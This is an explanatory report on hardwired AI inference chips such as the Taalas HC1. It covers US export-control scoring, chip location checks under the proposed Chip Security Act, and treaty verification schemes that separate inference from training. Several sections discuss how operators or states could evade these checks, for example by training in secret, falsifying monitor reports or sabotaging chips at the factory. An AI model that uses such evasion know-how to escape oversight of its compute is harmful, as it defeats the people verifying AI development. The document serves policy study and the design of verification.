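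This change addresses the H20's advantage but not the HC1's. The definition counts only traffic between a chip and its DRAM, the type of memory in HBM and graphics cards. The HC1 reads its weights from mask ROM and its cache from SRAM, so it would apparently score zero. A conventional chip would need about 51,000 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth to match it, nearly eight times the limit. The bureau could close the gap by counting the rate at which weights reach the arithmetic circuits, whatever kind of memory holds them. The gap matters less for chips that store weights in SRAM and load them as software. Groq's first chip, for example, performs 750 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 6,000, so paragraph a already covers it.

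The case-by-case policy comes with conditions. For each product, a company may send China at most half as much processing performance as it has sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment. A Chinese cloud company that buys the chips needs permission to pass on weights trained on them. A hardwired chip would meet the last condition automatically because it can't train a model.

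The same score also limits remote use. Since 19 November, data centres outside the United States have needed a licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Reaching that total takes about 760 H100s, or roughly 5,500 HC1s if the rule counts HC1s at all.

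### Older factories and no stacked memory

Export controls on finished chips work partly because China has trouble making its own. Two of the main obstacles are HBM and the most advanced manufacturing processes. The bureau controls HBM directly through paragraph c of 3A090, which requires a licence to send China any memory stack that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. This includes all the HBM in current AI chips.

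A design like the HC1 avoids the first obstacle completely, because it needs no HBM, and avoids part of the second. TSMC makes the HC1 on a 6-nanometre process, and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, has produced 7-nanometre-class chips for several years without the most advanced lithography machines. Li's proposed chip would need only a 28-nanometre process, which uses planar transistors. None of its area would therefore count in calculating performance density, which would be undefined. The TPP limit would still apply, but a version with 7 billion weights running at 20 tokens a second would have a TPP of only about 2.

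Hardwired chips need a lot of silicon, which is a serious drawback for a country short of factory capacity. A trillion-weight model would need 125 chips at the HC1's density. A standard wafer holds about 60 chips of that size, so one copy of the model would take about two wafers even with no defects. With 4-bit weights, the same model would fit in the memory of six H20s, which take up a tenth of a wafer. The hardwired copy would answer much faster, but each model update would require another two wafers per copy.

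Hardwired chips still need HBM for long conversations, as in the design by Liu and colleagues. A Chinese hardwired chip without HBM would therefore work best for short tasks such as translation or classifying messages.

That design, by a team mainly from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is also the clearest evidence of Chinese interest in hardwired models, though it shows expertise rather than production. It could still matter for export controls because the factory adds the weights last, so a foreign foundry might supply half-finished wafers and a Chinese foundry might add the model. Nobody is known to have tried this, but if someone did, officials would have to decide how to score a chip that can't compute anything yet.

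Congress may tighten controls on older processes too. The MATCH Act, which lawmakers want to pass together with the Chip Security Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own rules. If hardwired chips make older factories more useful for AI, controls on factory equipment matter more relative to controls on HBM.

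### Exporting a model instead of a computer

There is a reasonable case for allowing exports of hardwired chips. An HC1 runs only one model, whose weights have been public since 2024, while a GPU is a general-purpose computer that can train models, run future ones and simulate weapons for five years or more. The HC1 also loses most of its value when a better model appears, and the customer then has to return to an American supplier, which gives the government another chance to refuse. This argument is based on the chips' design and isn't official policy, and the bureau's rules don't distinguish between a fixed model and a programmable processor.

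The case is strongest for small, open models and weakens as the models improve. Large-scale censorship, surveillance and automated hacking all depend on inference, and a fixed model may be good enough for them. Adapters would let the buyer tune the model for the task.

Inference can also produce training data. At the claimed speed, an HC1 would generate about 1.5 billion tokens a day, so 10,000 of them would generate nearly 15 trillion a day, about as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Text from a model with 8 billion weights would be of limited use to a leading developer, but text from a much stronger hardwired model could help a rival copy that model's abilities.

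A chip with a secret model raises a different concern, because exporting the chip also exports the model's weights, which a well-equipped laboratory could eventually read from the wiring. A company can export GPUs without exporting its best models. A sensible rule for hardwired chips would therefore be based on the model as well as the chip's speed. A licence officer could ask what the model can do, whether its weights are already public and which adapters the chip accepts. These questions have definite answers for a hardwired chip, but not for a GPU, whose future uses are open.

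### The Chip Security Act

An export licence does little if the chips are then diverted elsewhere. Smuggling is large enough to matter, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers are bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to check where their chips end up.

As introduced in May 2025, the bill applied to chips in entry 3A090, computers that contain them, and goods in a few related or successor entries. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes other parts of the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, every covered chip that a company exports, or moves within or between foreign countries, would need a "chip security mechanism" that helps show whether anyone has diverted it. The mechanism could be software,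 firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Either periodic audits at the customer's site or location checks over the network would be enough. The Commerce Department would choose among the options.

Rehman, who has no legal training, makes a sound practical objection to the word "periodic". If a customer knows when the auditors are coming, it can move incriminating equipment before they arrive. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for this reason.

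The deadlines are long. Commerce would have one year after enactment to require the basic mechanism and to issue a rule making companies tell the bureau whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, or whenever they found signs of tampering. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and could take another two to require them. If the president signed the bill this month, basic checks might start in December 2027 and stronger ones in December 2030. A hardwired chip exported today could be obsolete before the basic checks start, and several generations of such chips could become obsolete before the stronger ones do.

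Whether the Chip Security Act becomes law depends on the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on the effort to attach the Chip Security Act and two other measures to the defence bill. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

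Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that his was the final approval the negotiators needed, and that they expected to release the text within days. They had apparently not released it by 5 December. The Chip Security Act is therefore likely to become law, but its definitions could still change.

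The third measure in the package, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

### Finding a chip by timing its answers

The network check works because no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private identity key and sends it back, and the landmark measures the time. If the round trip takes *t* seconds and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip can be no farther away than

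*d* = *v* × *t*/2.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If a chip replies to a landmark server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, there and back, it is at most 500 kilometres away. A smuggler who used radio instead of fibre could raise this limit to 750 kilometres, still well short of southern China. Delays from slow networks and busy computers only make the chip look farther away. The check can therefore raise false alarms, but the owner can't make a distant chip look close without giving the chip's key to a device near the landmark. Using several landmarks narrows down the chip's location.

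The most thorough assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They judged each tracking method on its accuracy, its resistance to cheating, whether outsiders can verify its results and whether inspectors can repeat it. Satellite positioning, video calls, inventory software, posting chips to an inspector and inferring a location from network connections all fell short on resistance to cheating, and some had other weaknesses. Only timing checks and physical inspections met all four criteria.

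The team then compared inspections with timing checks on cost. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise told Tavenner that the team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did. The result depends on the costs and smuggling rates assumed in the simulation, but it is unusually consistent. The team still recommends inspections as a supplement, because someone has to visit the site when a chip fails its timing check.

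CSET concludes that location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that policymakers have paid too little attention to their shortcomings. One shortcoming is limited precision. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET for a best accuracy of about 20 miles, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to tell one data centre in a city from another. Another is that when a chip stops answering, the check can't show whether a smuggler disconnected it or it broke down.

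CSET would let companies choose their own method at first and have the bureau decide after a trial period whether to impose one. It also recommends that a certified third party run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest.

Chip companies opposed the bill. In August 2025 Nvidia publicly argued that hidden access and remote off-switches would give hackers a way into its chips and damage trust in American technology. Foreign suspicion already existed, as the Chinese internet regulator had summoned the company a few days earlier to explain alleged tracking features in the H20. But a timing check needs only a signature from a key that many chips already have, not hidden access or an off-switch.

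Nvidia's private view seems to have been milder. Newsroom America, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the company told Representative Bill Foster that the tracking requirements in his bill were technically doable. Nvidia's recent behaviour supports that account. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the company announced on 30 November that it would require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software.

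The software estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about 1% of the AI chips Nvidia had shipped by the end of 2025. Nvidia runs the system itself instead of leaving it to a third party. It has given no date for the new requirement.

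### Would specialised chips be covered, and could they answer?

If the final act keeps the 2025 definition, it will cover an HC1 only if the chip falls under 3A090, which the estimate above does not settle. A hardwired chip in a toy, phone or laptop would be exempt unless its TPP reached 4,800. Such chips would also be the hardest for a regulator to track, since there could be millions of them and few would be online all the time.

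Taalas hasn't disclosed whether the HC1 has an identity key. Without one, the card can't prove that it sent a reply. The server around it could answer with its own key, but that would only locate the server, and someone could remove the cards and leave the server in place. Adding a key to a future version should cost little compared with the rest of the chip. Until then, an exporter could use audits, which the bill also allows. Auditors could easily identify and count cards that hold a known model.

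Jalapeño is a clearer case. Each chip can perform about 13,200 trillion four-bit operations a second, so its TPP is nearly 53,000, eleven times the main limit. Its memory bandwidth is also more than twice the ceiling for case-by-case review. The Chip Security Act still wouldn't cover a chip in an American data centre, because it applies to chips abroad. If OpenAI installed Jalapeños in a foreign data centre, the act would apply even though OpenAI both supplied and used them.

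Smuggling is less likely in that situation because the chips don't pass through distributors and resellers. They would also be of little use to a thief without OpenAI's software. But OpenAI would be reporting on itself, so CSET's case for independent landmarks is stronger here than for Nvidia's customers. OpenAI hasn't said whether Jalapeño can sign a reply. If it can, the check would show where the chip is but not what it is computing. A signed reply from a hardwired chip would also identify its main weights.

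## Plan A: proving that a data centre is only running inference

If countries agreed to slow AI development, they would want proof that each other's data centres were not secretly training new models, not just knowledge of where the chips were. Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes such an agreement between the United States and China and the technology that would verify it.

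### Two proposed agreements

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence and to delay its development until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the plan, explains that the countries would jointly oversee the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side could audit. The planners estimate that the countries could find 98.5% of existing chips.

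Companies would still train new models, but only under supervision and below a ceiling on ability that both countries would raise together. A data centre that only served customers could run approved models but not train new ones.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is stricter. It bans training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Even Llama 3.1 8B took about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each training token. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Companies could keep running existing models there, so inspectors would again have to tell inference from training. MIRI acknowledges that the agreement would give up America's lead in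 AI, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets during inspections.

Cankaya, also of MIRI, suggests requiring developers to keep reasoning readable and to register a hash of every version of a model during training. They would also need approval before using a model, even internally, and would have to prevent banned uses such as fraud. Inspectors could not enforce these rules just by measuring a data centre's total computation, because they would need to know which model did what.

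The checks don't have to make secret training impossible, since some chips will escape monitoring anyway. Suppose that inspectors monitor 98.5% of the world's chips and slow any training on them by a factor *s*. The capacity left for secret training, as a share of the world total, is

0.985/*s* + 0.015.

With *s* = 66, the monitored chips would contribute about as much as the hidden ones, and the total would be 3%. Raising *s* to 1,000 would reduce the total only to 1.6%, so above *s* = 66, finding more of the hidden chips would help more than tightening the checks.

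### Limits on data between racks

Large training runs spread the work over many racks of chips. Each rack processes different examples, and after every step the racks have to combine their calculated changes to the weights. In inference, each rack can receive questions and send answers without exchanging data with the others. Inspectors could therefore remove the fast network between racks and limit the speed of the remaining connection.

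Suppose the limit is 10 megabytes a second and the model has a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a full update takes

10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 10<sup>7</sup> = 100,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours. A training step normally takes around 10 seconds, so ordinary training would be about 10,000 times slower. Text would hardly be affected. At two bytes per token, the same connection could carry 5 million tokens a second.

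In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. They measured the traffic between the servers during training and inference.

| Workload | Traffic between servers, megabytes a second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2,000–3,000 |
| Training with infrequent updates | Spikes of about 150–200 |
| Generating images | Up to about 0.7 |
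| Answering questions in text | About 0.01 on average |

A limit of 1 megabyte a second separated training from inference in every case. Training with infrequent updates reduced total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the monitor still detected it. The software was easy to build and reveals only how much data moves, not what the data contains.

However, the test used only four chips, far fewer than a large data centre has, and the monitoring software ran on the machines it was checking, so a dishonest owner could have falsified its reports. Amodo Design, an engineering firm that works on AI verification, has built a prototype limiter in separate networking hardware. An operator also needs an exception to the limit to load an approved model, which would otherwise take as long to arrive as a full update.

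The biggest uncertainty is how little communication training will need in future. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that better methods could bring the amount below the limit. The limit also does little to restrict small changes to a model, because a file like the 80-megabyte adapter for Llama 2 7B described earlier would arrive in eight seconds.

### Recording traffic and replaying a sample

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. In Cankaya's design, taps at the edge of each group of chips calculate a hash of everything that goes in and out. The company keeps the data, and only the hashes leave the building. The verifier can later pick hashes at random and require the company to produce the matching records for inspection inside the data centre. The company can't rewrite a record afterwards because the new version would have a different hash.

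*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a version in which processors belonging to rival parties check each other's hashes. Taps are already common outside AI. Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices to record traffic on its Frankfurt exchange. But Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists several open problems with tapping the fastest connections between AI chips, including whether the light signal would still be strong enough after a splitter divides it. These problems are one reason to tap the slower connections that carry questions and answers instead.

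A record shows what went in and out, but not that the declared model produced the output. Replay tests this by running the same model on the same input again. If the verifier replays a random fraction *p* of the records and *m* of them are false, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

If one record in a thousand is replayed, the chance of catching at least one false record is 63% when there are 1,000 false records and over 99% when there are 5,000. Even if each replay required ten times as much computation as the original, the checks would use only about 1% of the data centre's capacity.

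Replay works best if the same calculation always gives exactly the same result, but GPUs don't normally work this way. The chip rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order may depend on how many other users are in the batch. Programmers can keep the order constant, though this slows the computation somewhat. The AI company Thinking Machines reports an overhead of about 5%, and DeepSeek describes its own as minimal. Both use such software in production training runs.

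Secrecy is a harder problem, because the replay machine has to process the company's model and its customers' conversations. If the verifier supplies the machine, the company will worry about leaks. Cankaya estimates in separate work that physical isolation could reduce hidden transmissions to a few kilobits a second for less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. At one kilobit a second, a trillion one-byte weights would take over 250 years to leak, but a 2,000-character trade secret would take only 16 seconds.

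### Emptying the memory

A chip may also hold data that never crosses a monitored cable. To check for this, the verifier fills the memory with random numbers, which can't be compressed, and then asks for the values at unpredictable positions. If the machine returns the right values quickly enough, its memory has little room for other data. The operator then reloads the approved model and resumes work.

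Wipes make the limit on data flow more effective. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack can receive at most 864 gigabytes a day, less than the 1,000 gigabytes in a model with a trillion one-byte weights. A daily wipe would therefore stop the rack from gradually receiving another model of that size. It would also erase any changes to the weights that had built up inside the rack.

The difficulty with wiping memory is how long it takes. In Amodo Design's first test, wiping a whole rack took about 24 hours and apparently left about 110 terabytes untouched. Most of the delay came from the solid-state drives, which also keep spare capacity that the server can't normally reach. Cankaya expects that wiping the faster working memory of a group of servers would take only tens of minutes. An operator that kept drives out of the racks and spent 45 minutes a day on wipes would lose about 3% of its computing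 time, compared with over 14% for a weekly 24-hour wipe.

### Checking a model without seeing it

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company could use one to show that a registered model produced a certain answer while keeping the weights secret. The verifier would not need a replay machine with access to the weights.

These proofs are extremely expensive. In informal experiments with tiny models, proving that a model had produced a token took over a million times as long as producing it. Sampling makes even this manageable in principle. If the company had to prove one token in every billion, the proofs would take

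10<sup>6</sup> × 10<sup>−9</sup> = 0.1%

of the computation. Researchers disagree about whether a proof would also have to cover all the earlier tokens in the conversation, which could make it thousands of times more expensive. Programming errors in proof systems have also allowed false statements to pass. Cankaya keeps these proofs as a second option until they improve.

Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose a different solution, which they call compartmentalisation. The company first registers one frozen copy of its model and software. It must then be able to divide its traffic into separate pairs of inputs and outputs, so that each output can be recalculated from the frozen copy and its own input. Each pair must satisfy

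input ≤ *a*, output ≤ *b*, computation ≤ *c*,

where *a*, *b* and *c* are agreed limits. The replay can run on the company's own machines, since the verifier only has to check hashes, sizes and computing time.

Large training runs far exceed such limits. A conversation of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes, whereas training on a trillion tokens, a small amount for a leading model, needs a million times as much input. Dividing the run into small steps doesn't help, because each step needs the intermediate state produced by earlier ones. For one of the largest current models, that state takes up 10–20 terabytes, at least five million times the size of the conversation. Compartmentalisation is promising because it protects secrets and doesn't require anyone to decide whether a program "looks like" training. However, it is new, and other researchers have yet to establish how well it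 withstands a determined opponent.

### MIRI's design without trusted chips

Attestation and secure processors could provide similar evidence from inside the chip, but both sides would have to trust whoever made the security hardware. Cankaya advises against relying on that trust. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a circuit by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding a component or altering the layout. Such changes are almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

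Cankaya's 2026 reference design therefore has each side rely on its own computers. Both sides would need to trust only simple parts without computing logic, such as the glass splitters that copy a light signal and one-way connections that prevent data from flowing back. The verifier's network taps send their hashes through a splitter, so the company sees exactly what the verifier sees. The company can calculate the same hashes from its own records and check that the taps haven't leaked anything else.

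When the verifier selects a record, at least three separate systems inside the data centre receive the same data, replay the computation and check whether the model and its use were permitted. The company trusts one of these systems, the verifier another and a third party another. A verdict is released only if all of them agree.

The replay needs fast AI chips, which neither side can fully inspect. In Cankaya's solution, a small, simple device gives the fast chip the inputs but not the output the company reported, so the chip can't fake a match. The device then compares the chip's output with the reported one, so only the device has to be trustworthy.

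The design assumes that a country wants to cheat without being caught. Cheating is then a bad bet if

*P* × *L* > *G*,

where *P* is the chance of detection, *L* the loss if caught and *G* the expected gain. This makes a small sample useful even against a powerful state. But a hardware fault can look like cheating, so the two sides need an agreed way to investigate mismatches. If every error counted as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, and if every violation could pass for an error, the deterrent would be lost.

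Cankaya's design goals are for the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be ready in weeks or months. The building would also need guards, cameras and sensors for stray radio and sound signals. At the beginning of December, David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, wrote that the tools were not yet ready to use. David, who is not an expert, argues that a treaty signed today would probably require countries to shut data centres down, and that better verification would allow them to turn the machines back on.

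Plan A's supporters expect the technology to take one to two years, which looks optimistic at the current pace. According to *Fides*, an open-source test project, Amodo Design has published a review of the 17 engineering tasks behind taps and replay, and rated only four as active.

### The same checks on a hardwired chip

The published proposals deal with ordinary AI chips, so the analysis below is inferred from how the checks work and what is known about the HC1 and similar designs.

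A hardwired chip's design is almost enough to prove that it is only running inference. Its main weights can't change, so it can't train a new model in the usual sense. Limits on data flow would matter much less, and they would be easy to meet. At two bytes per token, an HC1 running at its claimed speed sends out about 34 kilobytes a second. A rack of 100 would need 3.4 megabytes a second for its answers, about a third of the limit in the earlier example.

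Larger models would send more data between cards. But the 50 cards of a trillion-weight model would fill five servers, so an operator could keep each copy of the model within one rack, where the traffic between cards would never cross a monitored connection.

Recording the traffic would also take little storage. One HC1 running at full speed would produce about 3 gigabytes of text a day, and 10,000 of them would produce about 29 terabytes, in addition to the text users sent in.

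The biggest gain for verification probably comes from the HC1's small memory. Even if all of the chip's transistors were SRAM, it would have only 1.1 gigabytes, and the real figure must be much lower. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM. An ordinary expansion slot that carries 4 gigabytes a second could fill 1.1 gigabytes in less than 0.3 seconds, so a verifier could test the chip's memory many times a day without a noticeable loss of service. The memory would have little room for a second language model, and the chip would probably lack the circuits to run one.

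But the server around the cards has an ordinary processor, memory and perhaps drives, so it would need the same checks as any other computer. A hardwired design that uses HBM for long conversations, such as the one by Liu and colleagues, would also have far more memory to wipe.

The adapter is the main part of the model that can still change. An operator would have to declare each adapter and register its hash. The tap could show which adapter entered the server, and a memory test could show which one the card was holding. An agreement would also need a rule for approving adapters, since they can weaken a model's safeguards. A cloud service might have thousands to assess. The simplest chip to verify would have no adapter memory, but its owner would lose the main way to repair its model.

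### Replaying a hardwired model

Replay needs an exact copy of the calculation. Because the HC1 uses rounded weights, a verifier that replayed its answers with Meta's original weights would find many differences even if nobody had cheated. Taalas would have to provide the rounded weights, the precision of the activations and the rounding rules for every step. Engineers could then emulate the chip in software on a GPU.

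Hardwired chips might make exact replay easier by making the arithmetic repeatable. If the HC1 adds whole numbers, the order of the additions doesn't affect the result, as long as no total exceeds the available range. Even with floating-point numbers, a fixed circuit may always add them in the same order. Taalas hasn't published enough to show whether either is true of the HC1. For an exact replay, the operator would also have to record any random numbers the system used to choose between likely tokens.

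One GPU could check many chips by reading only a sample of their output. Reading the full output of one HC1 takes 272 trillion operations a second, as calculated earlier, but reading one record in a thousand takes only 0.27 trillion. An H100 running at a third of its peak speed could therefore keep up with about 1,200 HC1s. Imitating the chip's arithmetic exactly would be slower, so the true number might be much smaller.

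The alternative is to replay the records on a second HC1. Since it would run at the same speed as the first, one spare chip could check a thousand others at the same sampling rate. The verifier could choose the spare at random from a delivery. This method shows that a chip of the declared type produced the answer, but not that the chip contains the declared model, because two chips made from the same masks would share any hidden fault and produce matching outputs. A verifier would therefore want to check at least some records in software too.

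Zero-knowledge proofs would have a more limited role. The HC1's weights are already public, so only the customers' conversations would need protection. If one token in a billion had to be proved, a chip running at full speed would need one proof every 16 hours. The HC1 couldn't produce the proof itself, so the data centre would still need some programmable processors.

Hardwired chips also seem well suited to compartmentalisation. The model is fixed in metal, and the HC1's rewritable memory is at least 9,000 times too small to hold the 10 terabytes of intermediate results from the earlier example. The verifier would mainly have to make sure that no adapter or long conversation carried information between declared tasks without appearing in the record.

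### Does the silicon match the declared model?

All of this depends on the chip containing the declared model. A verifier can hash the weights in an ordinary chip's memory, but a hardwired chip has no weight file to hash, so someone has to check that the physical circuit matches the declared weights. There appears to be no published procedure for this, but a verifier could combine three kinds of evidence.

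Inspectors could start at the factory, where Plan A already includes auditors to make sure that new chips go to approved data centres. For a design like the HC1, they could compare the two masks that carry the model with the wiring that the declared weights should produce. This would cover every chip made from those masks. Taalas would have to reveal how it translates weights into wiring, at least inside a secure room, and inspectors would have to follow the chips from the factory to the data centre.

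Inspectors could also take finished chips apart. If a fraction *q* of the chips differ from the design, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If 1% differ, inspectors would have to examine about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of finding one. At the $450,000 per chip estimated earlier for a full laboratory analysis, that would cost $135 million. Photographing only the two relevant layers would be far cheaper, and good supervision at the factory would justify a smaller sample, but inspectors still wouldn't do this every month.

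Finally, a verifier could test the chip's behaviour by sending it random text and comparing its outputs with those of a software copy. This would reveal a different model almost immediately. Small changes would be easier to detect if the chip also output its activations, because a changed weight can alter them without changing the next token. Behavioural tests can't rule out a hidden function that responds only to rare inputs.

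Cankaya's warning about sabotage in the factory also applies here, because photographs could match the approved design and still miss a change in the silicon's chemistry. Hiding a whole second language model would be much harder, because billions of weights need billions of transistors and the HC1 is already close to the maximum size of a single chip. Inspecting the silicon should therefore add to the evidence from taps and replay, not replace it.

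If the model is secret, the inspection could reveal the weights, so the comparison would have to take place in an isolated room inside the data centre or factory, like the one Cankaya proposes for replay. Only the verdict could leave the room. Open models such as Llama don't have this problem.

### What a data centre can do without training

A data centre that runs only inference can still help develop new models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that reinforcement learning is mostly inference, with a small amount of conventional training. A hardwired chip could generate the attempts at tasks used to train a model on a GPU elsewhere, although the chip's own model would stay the same during that training. In the data a tap collects, both these attempts and training data written for another model look like any other text.

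A capable model could also do AI research, such as writing programs, proposing experiments and interpreting results for a project on other hardware. Fixing its weights wouldn't prevent this, and the speed of a hardwired chip would make the model more productive. An agreement to slow AI development therefore has to regulate what models do, not only whether their weights change. Plan A would make AI research public to all parties. Cankaya would have automated inspectors check the sampled conversations for banned uses.

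*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests a less drastic measure that doesn't depend on separating training from inference. Companies would log every workload and publish the share of their computing capacity used to make models more capable. In one example, slowing development reduces that share from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. Dean and Larsen, who both worked on Plan A, argue that simple logging would be too unreliable to verify a slowdown. With stronger auditing, they think the error could be kept to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat.

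The researcher Tom Davidson has criticised Plan A for allowing large stocks of computing power to build up, which countries could quickly turn to AI development if the agreement broke down. Hardwired chips would have a clear advantage in that case because, judging by the chip's design, companies could not turn a warehouse of HC1s into a training cluster. However, whoever controlled the chips could still immediately use them to do research or produce data.

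Hardwired chips would be much harder to monitor outside data centres. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. A hardwired chip would suit many of these devices because it needs neither HBM nor a connection to a data centre.

Price would also no longer be a good guide to which chips to regulate. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says Plan A would mainly affect chips like the $40,000 H100, which can't be in a phone or laptop that costs less than the chip. But Li's proposed device with a hardwired 7-billion-weight model would cost about $190.

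MIRI's threshold would have a similar weakness if officials used processing performance to calculate how many H100s a hardwired chip equals. At an estimated 2,176 points each, about 116 HC1s equal 16 H100s. That many HC1s could produce nearly 2 million tokens a second without having to be in a monitored facility.

### The cost of many kinds of chip

Any agreement would have to cover a mixture of GPUs, custom accelerators and perhaps hardwired chips. Taps and limits on data flow adapt fairly easily because they involve the cables, not the inside of the chip. Replay is harder to adapt because each design may round numbers differently and need its own software, and each new version may require further tests. Memory wipes also depend on where each machine can store data.

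These costs are proportionally largest for rare chips. If adapting the checks to a new design costs $20 million, operators must buy at least $2 billion worth of that design to keep verification within 1% of the hardware cost, the limit Cankaya would like. With a 10% limit, $200 million would be enough. A company with only a few unusual chips might find it cheaper to keep them out of monitored data centres, which an agreement could hardly allow.

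For hardwired chips, the amount of verification work depends on how much stays the same between models. Inspectors would have to check only the new masks and replay software for each model if the platform were shared, but would have to start again each time if every model came on a different one. A country that wanted cheap inference and easy verification could approve a few platforms and require manufacturers to publish their chips' arithmetic in advance.

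Accounting for the chips would also become more complicated. Dean and Larsen's example log lists Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips separately because an hour on one is not equivalent to an hour on another. An hour on an HC1 has no fixed equivalent in GPU hours, because the chip can do many GPU hours' work when a task needs Llama 3.1 8B to answer one user quickly, but is no use for a task that needs any other model. A log that recorded the model's name and the number of tokens would describe the chip's work better than one that counted hours.
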